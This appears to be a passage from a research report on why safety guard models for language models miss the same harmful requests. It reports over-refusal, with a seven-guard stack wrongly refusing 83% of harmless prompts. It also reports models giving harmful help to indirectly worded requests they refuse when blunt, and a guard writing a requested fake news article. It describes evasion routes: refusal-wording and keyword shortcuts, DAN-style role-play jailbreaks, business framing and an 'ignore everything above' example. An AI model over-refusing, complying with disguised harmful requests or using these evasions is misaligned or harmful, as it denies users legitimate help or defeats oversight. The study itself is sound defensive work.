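Some of the guards also report whether a reply is a refusal. When WildGuard's verdict changed from "harmful" to "harmless", its refusal label also changed from "compliance" to "refusal" in about 62% of cases, compared with about 19% for Qwen3Guard 8B. The wording can therefore change the harm verdict even when the guard still labels the reply as compliance.

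### Suppressing the refusal shortcut

Feng and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the models. They learned an on-off switch for each of the network's internal components, its attention heads and neurons. They trained the switches to isolate a small group of components that reproduced the mistaken verdicts on their own, while the remaining components still gave the original correct answers. This training used up to 300 examples in which a refusal had changed the verdict, plus 150 ordinary ones. The researchers then permanently disabled the components linked to the mistakes.

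Across seven guard models, the average share of harmful replies that went undetected because of an added refusal fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on WildGuard's test set. The seven exclude the two Nemotron models because the shortcut barely affected them. For WildGuard, the rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. The method also worked for refusals in the middle and at the end of replies, although its training examples had them only at the beginning. It was less successful for GuardReasoner 1B, whose rate remained at 11.7%.

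Finding the components takes only a few hours on one high-end graphics processor, and the altered model runs without an additional step. Average F1 on WildGuard's test set fell by only 0.3 points, but some models lost more, including Qwen3Guard 0.6B, which fell from 76.3 to 73.4. WildGuard recognised 93.1% of genuine refusals after the change, down from 98.0%.

The average can mislead. For example, Llama Guard 3 1B's recall rose from 64.2% to 77.3%, but its F1 fell slightly, which implies that its precision dropped from about 70% to 56%. Part of its improvement may therefore come from flagging more text in general. The results also depend on which components are disabled. When the researchers disabled only neurons in WildGuard, refusals placed at the beginning stopped changing its verdicts, but its F1 fell from 75.9 to 41.6.

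This remedy depends on knowing about the shortcut in advance, since the training examples have to contain it. Other shortcuts would need their own tests and examples.

### Keywords in prompts

Input guards can learn shortcuts too. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found that safe prompts in WildGuard's training data are often questions, while harmful ones are often instructions to write or create something, even though neither form makes a prompt safe or harmful.

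The team looked for words that were both common and closely tied to one label. For a word *w* and a label *y*, they calculated

LMI(*w*, *y*) = P(*w*, *y*) × log(P(*y* | *w*) / P(*y*)),

where LMI stands for local mutual information. If each prompt counts once, the cue in the worked example has an LMI of 0.45 × ln(0.947 / 0.5), or about 0.29. A word found in only 20 unsafe prompts and no safe ones would predict the label perfectly but score only 0.007, because it is too rare to help with most of the data.

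Tasawong and colleagues built meaningless prompts from between 1 and 100 words associated with the harmful label. WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which was trained on Aegis 2.0, generally flagged more of these prompts as the number of words grew, which didn't happen with prompts made of random words. The result is suggestive, but a long string of hostile words isn't a typical safe prompt.

In another experiment, closer to the misses that concern this report, the researchers added words associated with the safe label to 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench, a public test set. WildGuard passed 20 of these prompts as safe and NemoGuard passed 135, compared with about 5 and 40 expected from their ordinary recall on OR-Bench. The effect is small for WildGuard but substantial for NemoGuard, which passed about a fifth of the prompts.

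The researchers also compared WildGuard's results on six test sets with the words in each set. They argue that WildGuard does best when those words resemble the ones in its training data. XSTest, a set of carefully written safe and harmful prompts, partly supports this claim. Its safe prompts contain many words that WildGuard's training data associate with safety, and WildGuard rarely flags these prompts. But the harmful prompts contain even more of these words, 36% on average, and WildGuard still catches 91.5% of them, so keywords seem to influence its verdicts without determining them.

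Reducing this influence improved either precision or recall but lowered the other. The team shuffled the words of each prompt to destroy its meaning, scored the shuffled version with WildGuard, and subtracted part of that score from the original one. At full strength, a correction for the harmful-associated words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but cut recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. A correction for the safe-associated words raised recall to 95.0% but cut precision to 65.1%. The keywords evidently contributed to some of WildGuard's correct classifications as well as its errors.

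### Harms that no dataset covers

Guard models can also miss the same requests because nobody collected examples of them, rather than because a cue misled them. The models then have to rely on what they learned from other harms, which may not be enough. The request about financial "haircuts" from Choi and colleagues is a plausible example.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, deliberately created gaps of this kind. He collected 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts. He then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input, on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. He measured them by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. For probes on Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when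 the test dataset was left out of training.

The effect of leaving a dataset out of training depends on the remaining data. The probes caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench without training on that dataset, but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench when it was the one left out. The effect also depends on the language model. With InjecAgent left out, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while one on the much smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Two classifiers with the same gap in their training data can therefore differ greatly in how many of the missing attacks they catch.

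Shortcuts could explain some of these losses. Fomin examined the 50 features that most influenced the probes and found that 28% to 44% of them, depending on the language model, owed much of their influence to particular datasets. But removing 14 such features from a Llama probe changed its AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features took over their role. He therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts caused the drop, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of missing examples.

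### Mistakes inherited from the same annotator

Two guard models can also inherit the same labelling errors if one language model annotated the data for both, but only errors that follow a pattern are likely to matter. For example, the annotating model might label harmful requests as safe when they use a certain kind of coded language. If it mislabels 5% of requests at random, the errors share no feature that a classifier could learn, and the correct labels on similar requests will mostly outweigh the wrong ones. The agreement rates between GPT-4 and human votes on WildGuard's data don't show how many of the disagreements follow a pattern.

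Refusal wording is one likely pattern. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested language models acting as safety judges and concluded that superficial features, including apologies, can sway them. A judge with this weakness could label a harmful reply safe because it opens with an apology, and a guard model trained on that label would learn the mistake.

These errors are also hard to detect. If the same language model labels both the training data and the test set, it will probably make the same mistakes in both, and a guard model that repeats them will be scored as correct. Human labels can expose the problem if the annotators don't make the same mistakes.

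### Shared datasets or a common habit

Shared datasets are an obvious explanation when several families of guard models use the same shortcut, but using similar language models to write the training data could also produce it. Safety-trained language models commonly refuse harmful requests, often with an apology. Any developer who uses them to write harmless replies is therefore likely to train a guard model to associate refusal with safety, even if the prompts are private. Under either explanation, guard models from different companies would respond to refusal wording.

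Llama Guard 3 1B showed a clear effect even though its developers fine-tuned it on private data, which fits the common habit better than the public pool as an explanation. But the undisclosed dataset may contain public material, so this doesn't rule out the public pool. In *The Illusion of Intent*, probes on several language models failed once the researchers removed telltale words, which either explanation could account for.

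Aegis 2.0 contains 5,200 harmless replies written by Google's Gemma 2. These include direct refusals, explanations of the possible harm, and offers of alternative help. The two guard models that learned from this dataset or its derivative barely responded to refusal wording, so training on safety data does not always produce this shortcut. Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix also both take prompts from HH-RLHF. For this shortcut, how developers obtained the replies seems to matter more than where they got the prompts.

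The keyword results point more directly to individual datasets. Tasawong and colleagues made separate lists of safe-associated and harmful-associated words from the training data of WildGuard and NemoGuard, then measured how often those words appeared in the same test prompts. For harmful prompts from two test sets, the table shows the average share of words that were on these lists.

| Test set | Word list | Safe-associated words | Harmful-associated words |
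|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's test set | WildGuard | 10.6% | 34.7% |
| WildGuard's test set | NemoGuard | 31.7% | 10.2% |
| XSTest | WildGuard | 36.2% | 13.5% |
| XSTest | NemoGuard | 12.4% | 42.6% |

Judged by keywords alone, the harmful prompts in XSTest look safe under the list from WildGuard's training data and harmful under the list from NemoGuard's. A habit common to all safety data would probably produce similar lists. If the guard models follow these cues, their keyword-related misses should often differ, and models that share one of these datasets should be more likely to miss the same prompts.

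Neither comparison isolates the effect of the data, because the guard models also differ in base language model, size and training methods. A cleaner test of the refusal shortcut would be to train the same model twice, once on WildGuardMix unchanged and once on a version with harmful replies that contain refusal wording.

Guard models that share a shortcut don't necessarily miss the same replies. Feng and colleagues report how often refusal wording misled each model, but not whether it misled them on the same replies.

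## What it means for two classifiers to fail together

To find out whether two guard models fail together, researchers need both models' verdicts on every harmful prompt in a test set, because recall doesn't show which prompts a model misses. They can then count the prompts both models missed and compare that count with the number expected if the misses were unrelated.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose two guard models each miss 200 of 1,000 harmful prompts, including 120 that both miss. All figures in this section's worked examples are invented.

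| | Second model misses | Second model flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model misses | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| First model flags | 80 | 720 | 800 |

The joint miss rate, the share of harmful prompts that both models miss, is 12%. If the misses were independent, a miss by the first model would not change the chance of a miss by the second. The second model would then miss 20% of the 200 prompts the first one missed, or 40 prompts, and the joint miss rate would be 4%.

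The error correlation, written φ (the Greek letter phi), puts this difference on a standard scale. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *p*₁₂ is the joint miss rate, then

φ = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to two lists that record each miss as 1 and each correct flag as 0. In the example, φ is 0.08 / 0.16, or 0.5. The same formula, rearranged, gives the joint miss rate:

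*p*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this identity to defences for language models. If two models each miss 20% of harmful prompts, their joint miss rate is 4% when φ is 0, 12% when φ is 0.5 and 20% when φ is 1. When φ is 1, every harmful prompt that gets past one model also gets past the other. The lowest possible φ for these two models is −0.25, at which they never miss the same prompt.

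*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to interpret intermediate values of φ, based on a closely related measure. When two classifiers have the same error rate, the two measures are equal, and a φ of 0.5 is what would result if the second model copied the first one's result on half the prompts and judged the other half independently.

The identity applies only when both models classify the same input. It doesn't cover an attacker who writes a different prompt to evade each model.

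### Why hard inputs make misses coincide

Two guard models can have correlated errors even if they share no training examples. Suppose half of all harmful prompts are easy and each model misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each model misses 35%. Each model then misses 20% overall. If the misses are independent within each half, the models will jointly miss 0.25% of the easy prompts and 12.25% of the hard ones, or 6.25% of all harmful prompts, and φ will be about 0.14.

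The misses coincide because a prompt that the first model misses is more likely to be hard. The probability that it is hard rises from 50% to 87.5%, so the second model's chance of missing it rises from 20% to 31.25%.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general version of this argument. They were studying systems in which several teams write programs for the same task, so that a mistake in one program need not bring down the whole system. For each input *x*, they defined θ(*x*) as the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on *x*. Other researchers call this the difficulty of the input. If two programs are random, independent picks from that population, then

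P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, a measure of how much difficulty varies between inputs. In the guard-model example the variance is 0.15², or 2.25%, exactly the gap between 4% and 6.25%. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the programs fail independently only if difficulty is the same for practically every input, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

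Differences in difficulty between prompts can also produce much larger correlations. If each model misses 80% of the hardest fifth of prompts and 5% of the rest, its overall miss rate is still 20%, but the joint miss rate is 13% and φ is about 0.56. Some of the measured correlation may come from labeling mistakes in the test set. If an annotator labels a harmless prompt as harmful, two accurate guard models will both pass it, and the researchers will count a joint miss.

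*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out, however, that difficulty depends on how developers build the programs, so it is not a fixed property of a prompt. If almost every guard model learned from public data with no financial jargon, the request about "haircuts" would be hard for almost all of them. Under the Eckhardt–Lee model, the resulting joint misses would count as an effect of difficulty, even though a gap in the public data caused them.

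Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods. An input can then have one difficulty for programs built with method A and another for programs built with method B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for it. Suppose the first guard model misses 5% of one half of the prompts and 35% of the other half, while the second model has the opposite pattern. Both models then miss 0.05 × 0.35, or 1.75%, of the prompts in each half. That is less than half the 4% expected if their misses were independent, and φ is about −0.14.

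A guard model that learned mainly from short, direct questions and one that learned mainly from long jailbreaks might complement each other in this way, but a developer would have to measure whether they do. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. They report one positive and one negative correlation from experimental data. The negative one came from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, and they describe it as rather contrived.

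Both theories also describe averages over all the programs that teams might have written. A particular pair can do much better or much worse.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independent failure is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other.

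Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that several programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on one million more cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while we would expect only about 127 from their separate failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

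Contact between students is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because all those found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem seem to have been harder than others, and students gave similar answers when the researchers asked which parts had caused the most trouble. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of the two. The same mistake can lead to very different failure rates. This one caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second one did.

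Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they had limited their conclusion to this one problem and accepted that redundancy might still help. Littlewood and colleagues report that three of the programs deciding by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, although some trios were less reliable than some single programs.

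The result may also apply to programs written by AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites two 2026 preprints that repeated the experiment with coding agents and found substantial shared failure. But classifying a harmful prompt is a different task from writing a program, so the experiment is a reason to measure how often guard models miss the same harmful prompts, not an estimate of that rate.

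### Accuracy, agreement and correlated errors

Two classifiers can have a high joint miss rate because each is weak or because their errors are correlated. Two guard models that each miss 30% of harmful prompts jointly miss 9% if their errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0), while two that each miss 10% jointly miss 5.5% if φ = 0.5.

Agreement between models is a poor measure of shared failure, because accurate models agree mostly when both are right. If two guard models each miss 5% of harmful prompts independently, they give the same verdict on 90.5% of them, nearly always because both catch the prompt. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a paper that compares image classifiers with people, accounts for this by comparing the observed share of matching outcomes with the share that two independent classifiers of the same accuracy would produce.

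The problem is worse if researchers correlate verdicts, rather than misses, on a test set that mixes harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose that half the prompts are harmful and that each model gets 10% of each half wrong, independently of the other model. The φ for their misses is 0, but their verdicts still have a correlation of 0.64 because both models classify most prompts correctly.

Papers on correlated errors also use different measures. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) defines error correlation as this report does, by correlating lists of errors. But its results for classifiers use φK, which has a different formula, so the two measures' values aren't directly comparable.

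### When φ is unreliable

When misses are rare, one or two prompts can change φ a lot. Suppose two guard models each miss 10 of 1,000 harmful prompts. If they share no misses, φ is about −0.01. With one shared miss it is 0.09, and with two it is 0.19. If each model missed 200 prompts instead, one more shared miss would raise φ by less than 0.01.

Ghanem proposes dividing the joint failure rate by the rate that independence predicts, but this ratio is just as unstable. For the models with 10 misses each, it would be 0 if they shared no misses and 10 if they shared one. If neither model misses anything, both measures are undefined.

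Even moderately sized test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. Klein and colleagues tested their measure in simulations of two equally accurate classifiers, with its true value set to 0.5. With 400 inputs, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide, and it was wider for very accurate classifiers. The 282 harmful replies that Feng and colleagues took from WildGuard's test set would give an even less precise estimate.

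The largest possible φ also depends on the two miss rates. If one model misses 10% of harmful prompts and the other 30%, the joint miss rate can't exceed 10%. Even if the second model misses everything that the first one misses, φ is only 0.51. In general, when *p*₁ is the smaller rate, the maximum is

φ_max = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))).

In Knight and Leveson's data, one program failed 323 times and another failed 936 times, including on all 323 inputs where the first failed. The second program therefore caught none of the first one's failures, yet φ was only about 0.59. Two guard models with a φ of 0.5 may likewise have moderately correlated misses or, if their miss rates are far apart, misses that overlap as much as those rates allow.

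A low φ doesn't rule out a shared blind spot either. Two guard models might both miss every prompt in a category that makes up 1% of all harmful prompts, such as requests in a particular coded language. If each model misses 20% of harmful prompts overall and their other misses are independent, φ is only about 0.04. Researchers who report one figure for a whole test set could easily overlook the category, so they should also report joint misses for each kind of harm and each kind of disguise.

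### Comparing a pair with a single model

If an application blocks a prompt whenever either of two guard models flags it, adding the second model can raise both recall and the number of false alarms, but can't lower either. Suppose that each model has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and that their false alarms are independent. Together they flag 9.75% of harmless prompts. In the first section's example, with 900 harmless prompts, they would raise about 88 false alarms, compared with 45 for one model alone.

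A single classifier could also catch more harmful prompts if its developer lowered its threshold and accepted as many false alarms as the two classifiers produce together. A fair test therefore compares the two classifiers with a single one at the same total false-positive rate, a requirement called the equal-budget rule.

The recall the single model would gain depends on how well its scores separate harmful from harmless prompts. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a common textbook assumption, a model with 80% recall at a 5% false-positive rate has about 88.3% recall at 9.75%. The table compares the pair with a single model at each setting.

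| φ for the two models' misses | Pair's recall | Gain over one model at 5% false positives | Gain over one model at 9.75% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.0% | 16.0 points | 7.7 points |
| 0.14 | 93.8% | 13.8 points | 5.4 points |
| 0.5 | 88.0% | 8.0 points | −0.3 points |

At a φ of 0.5, the second model seems to add eight points of recall, but lowering the first model's threshold would add slightly more. The second model also adds little when both models' thresholds are raised until the pair flags only 5% of harmless prompts. If φ stays at 0.5, the pair's recall is then about 81%, compared with 80% for one model.

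The result also depends on whether the two models' false alarms coincide. If these also have a correlation of 0.5, the pair flags about 7.4% of harmless prompts. A single model with the same false alarm rate has a recall of about 85%, three points below the pair's. Correlated errors hurt the pair on harmful prompts but help it on harmless ones, because two false alarms about the same prompt block only one prompt.

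Developers should measure the false-positive rate of two combined classifiers directly instead of calculating it from their separate scores. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the results for individual safeguards and estimated that their stack of seven would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%.

Two guard models take more computing power than one, so a buyer might also compare the pair with a single larger model that uses about as much. Littlewood and colleagues make a similar point about software, where the money for a second program could instead be spent on improving the first.

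### Recall on the first model's misses

For a buyer who already runs one guard model, the most useful figure is the second model's recall on the harmful prompts that the first one misses:

*r* = 1 − *p*₁₂ / *p*₁.

Alotaibi and Ahmed show that adding the second safeguard reduces the overall miss rate by *p*₁ × *r*, where *p*₁ is the first model's miss rate and *r* is the share of those misses that the second model catches. The correlation between the two models' misses is φ. If both models miss 20% of harmful prompts, *r* is 80% when φ is 0, about 69% when φ is 0.14, 40% when φ is 0.5 and zero when φ is 1. The second model's published recall would be 80% in every case.

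Unlike φ, this figure depends on which model the buyer already has. In the pair of programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment, the one with 936 failures would have corrected none of the other's 323, while the one with 323 would have corrected 613 of the other's 936, or about 65%.

Measuring *r* takes a large test set, because only the first model's misses count. If the second model catches 40% of 200 such misses, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. With 20 misses, it is about 21 points.

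The buyer also needs to know how many harmless prompts the second model would newly flag. In the worked example, lowering the first model's threshold until it flagged 9.75% of harmless prompts would catch about 42% of the harmful prompts it had missed. A second model that added the same number of false alarms would have to catch more than 42% of those missed prompts to be worth running.

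## Whether guard models miss the same requests

The argument's third premise is that guard models miss the same harmful inputs. Fair evidence supports this for indirectly worded requests and some well-known jailbreaks, but most of it comes from two studies. The standard public benchmarks are of limited use for testing it because many of them resemble the models' training data.

### Why public benchmarks can hide shared errors

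Many test sets are held-out parts of the collections that developers train on. For example, WildGuard's test set is part of WildGuardMix, and Aegis 2.0 has training and test splits. The held-out prompts are new to the model, but they usually come from the same sources and have the same gaps. Several guard models could therefore score well on these tests while all missing a kind of request that is absent from the whole collection.

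A model may also have been trained on the test prompts, a problem known as benchmark contamination. This raises its score on those prompts without making it better at recognising others. Developers may not know it has happened if the prompts were in the pretraining text.

Fomin's probes did worse when the test dataset was left out of training, which shows that testing on a familiar dataset can make a classifier look better than it is. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues cite this result in *GuardNet* (2026) and report a similar one for their own detector, which combines three small neural networks to look for jailbreaks and prompt injection. An early version did well on data like its training set, but its F1 was only 0.46 on an unseen dataset. A later version scored 0.87 on 50 prompts written for the project by a language model and 0.67 on JailbreakBench, a public test set.

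GuardNet's score of 0.67 on JailbreakBench is no better than a detector would get by flagging every prompt, since half of the 200 prompts are harmful. The drop may partly be because GuardNet was built to detect attempts to manipulate a model, while most of the harmful prompts are plain requests, such as one for a phishing email.

### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts. The 1,300 prompts from public datasets included jailbreaks shared online, harmful requests from JailbreakBench and ordinary messages to a chatbot. The other 145 were new, and many presented a request as business or academic research. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones.

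These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the public set contains 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set contains 135 harmful and only 10 harmless ones. A guard model that labels nearly every prompt harmless gets most of the 500 harmless prompts right, so its accuracy is higher on the public set even if it is equally bad at recognising harmful prompts in both.

Recall on the harmful prompts alone is a fairer comparison, and the published figures allow an estimate. Qwen3Guard classified 1,183 prompts correctly in the public set. It passed 91.2% of harmless prompts overall, which would account for about 456 of those. The remaining 727 are harmful prompts it flagged, for a recall of 91%. In the new set it classified 49 prompts correctly, about nine of them harmless, so it flagged about 40 of the 135 harmful prompts, or 30%.

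The table gives the same estimate for the nine models that have separate results for each set. The estimate assumes that each model passes harmless prompts at the same rate in both sets.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
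| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is real, because its recall on the new harmful prompts could not be higher than 36% even if it had wrongly flagged all ten of the new harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall fell by only about three points, which is within the margin of error for 135 prompts. Most of the large losses were among models that did well on the public prompts.

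Young suggests that contamination or overfitting to public data may explain the drop, but accepts that a change in prompt style could also have caused it. Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B may be better choices against new attacks because their scores fell least. That advice is risky because a guard model that gave random verdicts would show no drop at all. Llama Guard 3 1B flagged 58% of all harmful prompts but also failed to pass 36% of harmless ones.

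Some of the labels are also debatable. The harmful prompts include "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?", which most people would read as a safety question. Others ask a shop to bend its returns policy, a request that few guard models prohibit. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but some of the new prompts that the guard models passed were probably not misses under the models' own policies.

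The sources listed in the paper add up to 1,545 prompts, which matches its stated total of 1,445 only if JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts are left out, as the estimates above assume. The results for some models depend on the instructions that came with each prompt. When Young tried seven templates for these instructions on five of the models, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one percentage point, while ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

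### Prompts that most of the models failed

Young also found 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten models got wrong. This count comes closer to measuring shared failure, but some overlap would occur by chance because several of the models miss more than half of all harmful prompts.

If the models' errors were independent, their published miss rates would give each harmful prompt about a 15% chance of being misclassified by seven or more of them. That comes to about 139 of the 935 harmful prompts, and almost none of the harmless ones. Using separate miss rates for the public and new prompts raises the figure to about 160. The actual number is nearly twice as high, so the models failed together more often than chance would explain, even after allowing for the difference between public and new prompts.

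Novelty can't be the whole explanation, because only 145 prompts were new, so at least 146 of the 291 came from public datasets. According to the paper, most of the 291 were role-play jailbreaks or requests framed as research. The role-play jailbreaks include versions of "Do Anything Now" (DAN), which tells a model to act as a character without restrictions. People were already sharing such prompts in 2022 and 2023, and ExpGuard's training data included a collection of them.

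Some of these failures may occur because the models are built to detect different things. *AprielGuard* treats harmful content and attempts to manipulate a model as separate problems. For example, an instruction to ignore everything above and reply with "Hello" is manipulative but harmless. The paper's comparison of guard models lists jailbreak detection as a feature of Granite Guardian and WildGuard, but not of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or MD-Judge.

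About 700 of the 800 harmful public prompts in Young's test are jailbreaks. One of the new prompts also includes an instruction to become DAN but contains no harmful request. A guard model that judges only the content of a request might reasonably pass it, as would every other guard model with the same scope. Differences in scope could explain why Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B have such low recall even on public prompts, while WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 8B do much better.

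The count of 291 may also include responses that contain no verdict. Nemotron Safety Guard answered as a chatbot would in 13.6% of cases, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. In one case, Granite Guardian wrote a fake news article instead of classifying the request for it. Overall, it flagged about half of all harmful prompts and passed only 12.5% as safe, which suggests that it gave no usable verdict on more than a third. An application that blocks anything without a clear "safe" verdict would still have stopped those prompts.

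The models failed most uniformly on 28 prompts that used the language of corporate security or business research, where they were wrong 96.8% of the time. The paper's percentages fit results from nine models, which would mean only eight of 252 verdicts were correct. At least 20 of the 28 prompts would then have received no correct verdict from any model, since eight correct verdicts could cover at most eight prompts.

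This looks like a shared blind spot, but here too that depends on whether the labels are correct. One prompt asks what processes a company has to detect "subtle machinery degradation". It mentions testing the company's vulnerability to tampering, but a maintenance contractor might ask much the same question. If the prompt is harmless, all the models gave the right answer.

### The same request in three wordings

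*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) avoids part of the labelling problem by changing the wording of a request while trying to keep its meaning. The study began with 647 harmful requests from Aegis 2.0 and two public benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. A language model rewrote each request in indirect, direct and blunt versions.

In one example, the blunt version is a request for a plan to rob an old woman and get away with it. The indirect version is a question about how a character in a story might quietly take financial advantage of an elderly neighbour.

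Two people checked 100 sets, each with an indirect, a direct and a blunt version meant to make the same request. They judged that the versions did so in 97% and 100% of the sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They had much more trouble telling direct from blunt versions, and put all three in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of the sets. Comparisons between indirect and blunt requests are therefore more reliable than those involving direct requests.

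Karne sent each version to Google's Gemma 4 31B eight times and counted the version as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help requested. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version.

To check whether the indirect requests were simply milder, and therefore reasonable to answer, the study judged each answer against the original request. Two automatic graders both rated Gemma's answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Human annotators judged nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful.

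The study then tested seven safety monitors on the same requests. Four were guard models that read the prompt, and three used Gemma's internal activity as it processed the prompt. Two of those three, a linear probe and an "attention" probe that learns which words to give more weight, were trained on 3,000 prompts from WildGuardMix. The third, Latent Guard, compares Gemma's activity with averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless WildGuardMix prompts.

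Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat. The last column of the table shows the number of misses among the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording.

| Monitor | Flagged, blunt | Flagged, indirect | Recall on indirect requests Gemma refused | Recall on indirect requests Gemma answered | Missed out of 344 |
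|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 45% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 44% | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 43% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |

Every monitor flagged fewer requests when the wording was indirect, and each caught a smaller share of the requests that Gemma answered than of those it refused. Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged 94% of the blunt requests, nearly all of which Gemma refused, but only 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. A monitor's recall on a whole benchmark can therefore overstate how much protection it adds, because a miss does little harm if the target model refuses anyway.

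Severity doesn't seem to explain this pattern. Within each of eight harm categories, the four guard models taken together still caught refused requests more often than answered ones. The results were similar with Alibaba's Qwen3 32B as the target model, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. Of the 470 requests that Qwen3 answered only when they were worded more softly, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 195, again the fewest of the four guard models.

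The number of misses depends heavily on the threshold. Raising the allowed false-positive rate from a strict 1% to 10% cuts WildGuard's misses from 177 to 39, but Llama Guard 3's only from 321 to 272. The number also depends on which ordinary prompts are used to set the thresholds. When Karne reset them with prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildGuard missed 258 of the 344 requests and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 270. But under both sets of thresholds, every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered.

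Indirect wording acts like item difficulty in the Eckhardt–Lee model. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of blunt and indirect requests, and Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard make independent errors within each group. Llama Guard 3 misses 6% of the blunt requests and 85% of the indirect ones, and Qwen3Guard misses 1% and 60%. Across the whole test, φ for their misses would be about 0.51, purely because both models miss indirect requests more often.

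### Changing the verdict without changing the text

To find out why indirect wording makes such a difference, Karne altered the internal activity of Qwen3Guard. Using half of the requests, Karne measured the average change in activity from the indirect version to the blunt one, then added that change while the model processed indirect requests from the other half. The text stayed the same, but the model's activity now resembled its activity for a blunt request.

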